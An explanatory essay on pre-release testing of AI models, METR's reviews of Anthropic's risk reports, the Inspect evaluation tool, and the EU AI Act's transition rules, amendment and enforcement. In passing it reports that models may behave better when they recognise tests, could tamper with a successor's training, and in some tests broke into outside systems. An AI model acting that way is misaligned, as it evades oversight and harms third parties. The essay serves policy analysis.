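Before a model is released, usually only its developer can test it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months, with help from outside experts, before releasing it in March 2023. That July, several companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The period before release became the normal time for a safety check because it was the last chance to fix a problem before the public could use the model.

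Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. The idea grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as short, standard descriptions of what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was much longer and concentrated on dangers. California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish certain information when they release a powerful new model, and lets them do so in a system card. This makes system cards, which companies invented, harder to drop, though companies can still choose most of the tests they report.

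Outside tests have tended to follow the same timetable. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos 5 before its release by sending it requests over the internet, with only a little extra information from Anthropic. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few sufficiently hard tasks to establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It had to rely partly on past trends to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

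Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses much of the danger. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and a model could do serious harm during that time, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders can't see by sending a model questions. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It would benefit from this change because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the argument is sound. Models can also recognise some tests and may behave better in them than in real use, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation.

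### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing goals of their own was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some non-public examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

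This is a serious criticism of the tests, even though the reviewers agreed with the conclusion. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, the argument for its safety will stop working as models improve. This was also METR's second such criticism in a year, after its review of an earlier report from February. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

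Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but redacted nothing. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

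The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a limit of the new access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

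The habit of testing late and from outside is therefore weakening, at least at one company, and nobody yet knows what will replace it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, this part of AI testing has no established standard yet, and the first methods auditors adopt could become the norm before anyone knows how good they are.

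### How Inspect could spread habits

Many testers share the same software. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for running AI evaluations, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a method of scoring the answers. Anyone can reuse these parts in another test. METR has moved its tests to Inspect from software it had built, and Epoch AI uses Inspect for SWE-bench Verified. Each new test for Inspect makes the program more useful to everyone else, so Inspect has a network effect.

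Good practice can spread with almost no extra effort when groups copy a test setup. In Epoch's setup, the model has no internet access and can't see any changes made to the code after the date of the fault report, so it can't look up the human fix. A group that copies the setup gets both protections, even if nobody there has thought of the danger. Inspect also keeps a detailed log of each run, so other people can check what a model did and how the test scored it.

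Poor practice can spread just as easily. Inspect runs each task once by default, which is reasonable for saving money but also makes a single attempt the easiest choice. A mistake in shared material can also reach everyone who uses it. In the four hacking incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that were meant to be offline. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

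Inspect's maintainers could become a control point, much like the equipment suppliers whose default settings decide which ciphers many mobile networks use. If they made several attempts the default, for example, most users would probably accept it. They can't force anyone to use their defaults, because users can change the settings or modify the program. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that bodies such as the UK institute should also help write formal standards, because they run tests themselves. A habit that began as a default setting would be harder to change once it was part of a formal standard.

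### Do benchmarks favour the systems they were built around?

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that benchmarks and the leading type of model reinforce each other. Researchers and investors focus on whichever approach scores well on the popular tests. Engineers then build better software and hardware for that approach, which raises its scores again and leaves other approaches further behind. Neural networks, the kind of system behind all the models discussed here, have had far more money and research time than Bayesian models, which calculate explicitly with probabilities. Nobody knows how well Bayesian models would perform with the same investment.

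The mechanism is plausible and is the same as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. It is harder to show that benchmarks drew much of the investment in neural networks. Neural networks have also succeeded at tasks that no benchmark was designed around, including proofs of famous mathematical problems, so they would probably have attracted investment without benchmarks.

Epoch AI gives every model it tests on SWE-bench Verified one file-editing tool in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, because these companies are the two leading suppliers of coding models. A newcomer whose model had learned to use different tools might score lower for that reason alone. Its easiest remedy would be to train the model on the leaders' tools, which would make those tools even more standard. Epoch's choice is still reasonable, because the tools have public specifications, other developers often adopt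 them, and they have changed little over several generations of models.

The main argument for keeping an old test is that people can compare results over time. If every new model came with a new benchmark, nobody could tell whether a lower score meant a worse model or a harder test. A common test also makes it harder for developers to choose the test that makes their model look best. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves list this kind of selection as a problem in fields without agreed benchmarks.

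Results may not be comparable even when a test keeps the same questions. When Epoch improved its tools, raised its limits on how much text a model could process and updated the test environment in February 2026, scores on the same problems rose significantly. Epoch had to retest the most important models, and its main chart now leaves out the older results. The value of comparison also depends on what the test measures. A programming test can still give a rough idea of progress after models have seen some of the answers, but a safety test may be worse than none if developers have trained their models to pass it, because a high score would give false reassurance.

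When a new test replaces an old one, testers can keep the results largely comparable by running both on the same models for a while. A crash laboratory can do something similar by testing two identical cars with different dummies. AI testers have less time to do this, because suppliers retire hosted models after about a year. After that, nobody outside the company can run a better test on the model, and its old scores may be the only public record of how it compared with its successors.

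## The EU AI Act and AI already on the market

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on some AI products that people were already using when it became law in August 2024. Providers of older general-purpose models have until August 2027 to comply. Older products for sensitive uses, such as recruitment software, can stay exempt until someone redesigns them. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for sensitive uses by 16 months, so more products can qualify for the exemption.

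### Which older products must comply

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build products on it. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

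High-risk systems fall into two groups. One is products for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. The other is mainly safety components in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical devices.

The transition rules are in Article 111 of the Act. Its third paragraph covers general-purpose models, and its first covers the EU's own large databases.

| Already on the market | Before | Must comply |
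|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |
| Parts of the EU's large databases | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
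| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, with machine-readable marks |

Suppose a company sells its first copy of a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027, a month before the duties begin. It can still sell identical copies to new employers in 2030 without meeting those duties. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes clear that the exemption applies to the type and model, so one early sale exempts all later copies. A competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 must comply in full.

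If the first company rebuilds its program in 2029 so that a language model decides whom to interview, that would almost certainly be a significant change, and the company would have to comply too. A version meant for public job centres would have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Without it, companies would have to upgrade or withdraw every old system by the same date, including those that work well. But it also gives a company a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even if a new one would be safer. The Safety Appliance Act, by contrast, gave railroads more time but required couplers on both old and new cars.

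How long the exemption lasts may depend on where a product gets its model. Suppliers retire hosted models about once a year, so a product that rents its model can't stay the same for long. Regulators and courts will have to decide when a new model is a significant change in design, which would end the exemption. A product that runs its own copy of an open-weight model could remain unchanged and exempt for many years, though other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to it. The Act does not require sellers to report exempt systems, so it will be hard to tell how many remain.

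The August 2027 deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 will probably matter less. Few of the hosted ones are likely to be in wide use by then, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about a year and a half before the deadline. The provider of an open-weight model can write the missing documents in time but can't add a safeguard to copies people have already downloaded.

### The Digital Omnibus

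The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before the first date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

In July 2025 the heads of several dozen European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission proposed its amendment that November. Negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute about regulated products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament voted in favour on 16 June, as recorded in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

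The official reasons were that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would follow to comply, and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be its contact point (Gao 2026, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai).

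Opponents saw the change as deregulation. It was part of a wider Commission package of changes to digital law, which more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions condemned as a historic rollback of people's rights. The amendment did weaken some duties as well as delaying others. For example, companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

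The official reason is fairly persuasive, though limited. European companies would have had to comply without a finished standard, which American railroads had for the coupler. They could have done so, since such standards are voluntary, but each company would have had to work out for itself what the law's general wording required.

The delay gave companies time to prepare, but it also moved the cut-off date for the exemption. Under the original timetable, a program for ranking job applicants launched in early 2027 would have had to comply. Now it is exempt for as long as its design stays the same. Lawmakers wanted to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection", but applicants rejected by such a program could have less protection for years. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties and kept the old cut-off date, so that products launched during the delay would have had to comply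 once it ended.

The Commission originally proposed to make the length of the delay depend on when the standards were ready, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The final law has fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless lawmakers postpone them again, as American regulators twice did with the coupler deadline.

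### The ban on nudification

The same amendment banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after lawmakers adopted it.

A company may not sell a system designed for this purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such pictures, unless it has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Those measures could include removing some images from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. Businesses and other organisations may not use any AI system to make such material. The exemption for older high-risk systems does not apply to banned practices, so the ban covers older systems even if their design stays the same.

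Lawmakers could move quickly because they were prohibiting a few specific results and did not have to wait for a risk-management standard or for outside bodies to certify products. The harm was also easy to recognise, and hardly anyone would openly defend it. Most of the high-risk duties concern less obvious harms. A recruitment program may be unfair in ways that only careful testing reveals, and people disagree about what a fair result would be. Narrow bans can therefore remove some of the worst uses quickly, but they are a poor substitute for general safety duties.

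Courts will have to decide which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" under the ban, and the answer will change as the safeguards and the methods of getting around them improve.

### What the Commission can do about a model

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers, which it can use one after another:

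1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk. In the most extreme case it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. These powers cover foreign companies that supply the European market. However, providers of models from before August 2025 aren't bound by the duties until August 2027, so they are unlikely to be in breach before then.

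So far the Commission has mostly used the first power. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

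The requests followed a summer in which, during tests, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a model recall.

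On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, and might open them that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). If it does, the cases will start about five months after the Commission gained its new powers. That is quick for a regulator, but the industry may have released several new models in that time.

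The cases could fail because of the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Many of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a product on the market, and a company may test a model for months before that. If the Commission loses on this point, the law would still require companies to manage the risks of released models, but it might not cover some of the most dangerous periods of a model's development.

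The AI Office is also small for the job. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more. Christoph cites a report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

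Using the strongest powers would also have political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a response. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI nevertheless urged the Commission to act early, telling Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She argues that enforcement is path dependent too, because companies that learn at the start that a vague answer is enough will have little reason to give better ones later. The EU's rules for large online platforms offer a mildly encouraging precedent. The Commission opened its first cases within months. It fined nobody in the first year, but Christoph thinks the cases led platforms to take the rules more seriously.

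### How standards fill in the law

The Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms. For example, a company must manage risks and use suitable data. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical detail. Once the EU publishes the reference to one of their standards in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. Most companies will probably follow the standards, which gives the people who write them considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

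The standards were still behind schedule when the Omnibus passed in July 2026. The amendment also added to the work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and older product safety laws together.

For their June 2025 paper *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about AI standards, focusing on international bodies such as ISO. CEN and CENELEC are adopting some of these bodies' standards directly. In other areas, experts have judged the international standards inadequate for the AI Act, so companies may face one set of voluntary standards worldwide and a stricter set in Europe.

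Forty-five countries take part in the main international committee on AI and 25 more observe, but small firms, campaign groups and poorer countries have much less say than large companies and richer countries. The work takes a great deal of time. One participant thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large technology companies have well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some companies also place experts on several countries' committees at once, which increases their influence because each country has one vote.

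However, interviewees said that OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent from work on the formal standards. These companies preferred newer, faster groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The companies with the most influence over the formal standards may therefore not be those with the most experience of the newest models.

### Should standards come early or late?

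Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should keep to mature topics and leave the newest problems to others. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. If a hosted model lasts about a year, up to three generations of models could be retired before the standard is finished. Standards bodies also need consensus, which is hard to reach while researchers still disagree about how to test a model.

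Some questions depend on values as well as technical knowledge. American employers often use a rule of thumb that a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models, where such disagreements are especially common, and caution that their findings may not apply to every other subject.

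They propose that formal bodies describe how a company should manage risk, while AI safety institutes and industry groups write the detailed tests and update them often. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports this. OpenAI abandoned that benchmark after 18 months, the shortest time ISO needs to produce a standard, so a formal standard requiring it would have been out of date by the time it was published.

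The Omnibus is an argument for starting early. Because the standards were late, lawmakers postponed the duties, and more products were exempted, possibly for years. As in Arthur's model, waiting also makes it harder to change course, because companies build their products and habits around whatever came first.

Leaving the newest problems to faster groups is also risky because these groups work more closely with AI companies, as Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge. A test that the companies helped design could become the norm before anyone else has examined it. Roberts and Ziosi also point out that the success of fast, informal groups in writing internet standards may not carry over to AI safety. Internet companies needed shared standards so that their products could connect, but a company has much less reason to adopt a standard that mainly protects other people, unless a government or a large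 customer insists on it.

The better choice probably depends on how hard a decision will be to reverse. A formal body gains little by fixing a test early, because tests are fairly easy to replace, but interfaces are much harder to change. Roberts and Ziosi saw little need for standards that connect AI systems, saying that AI is not like a rail gauge, but the leading assistants now share the Model Context Protocol. The protocol has changed too fast for ISO to have written it. A formal body could still agree on a few minimum requirements, for example that a server must check who is asking before it releases private data, and let the protocol's developers decide how to meet them. The same approach could work for incident reports and records of which model a product contains, because everyone benefits from a common format even while the tests keep changing.

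### What the law can still reach

Hosted services are the easiest to retrofit, since one update reaches every user. The EU gave companies only four months to add machine-readable marks to the output of generators already on the market. Pictures made before the rules began don't need labels, and nobody could realistically find them all.

The Act also covers an old high-risk system once its design changes significantly. This works well for products that companies update often, but badly for those they install once and leave unchanged, such as software built into a machine.

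The Commission controls access to the European market, which gives it power over companies with business to lose there. It could order a provider to stop offering a hosted model in Europe, and the provider could comply within hours. But a company might leave Europe instead of adding a safeguard. Europeans would then lose the product, while people elsewhere would keep using it without the safeguard, possibly in ways that also harm Europeans.

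The Commission can do far less about downloaded copies. It can order a provider to withdraw an open-weight model, and websites can delete it, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained easy to find after its publisher removed it. The nudification ban makes some allowance for this, because the corrections expected of a provider under the law when people get around a model's safeguards depend on how the provider released the model, including whether the release was open.

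Authorities can still find and act against a business that runs a nudification service on an old open-weight model, because it has to advertise and take payments. The AI Act's ban on use does not cover someone who runs the same model at home for purely personal purposes. Criminal law may cover what that person makes, but the police would first have to find out about it.
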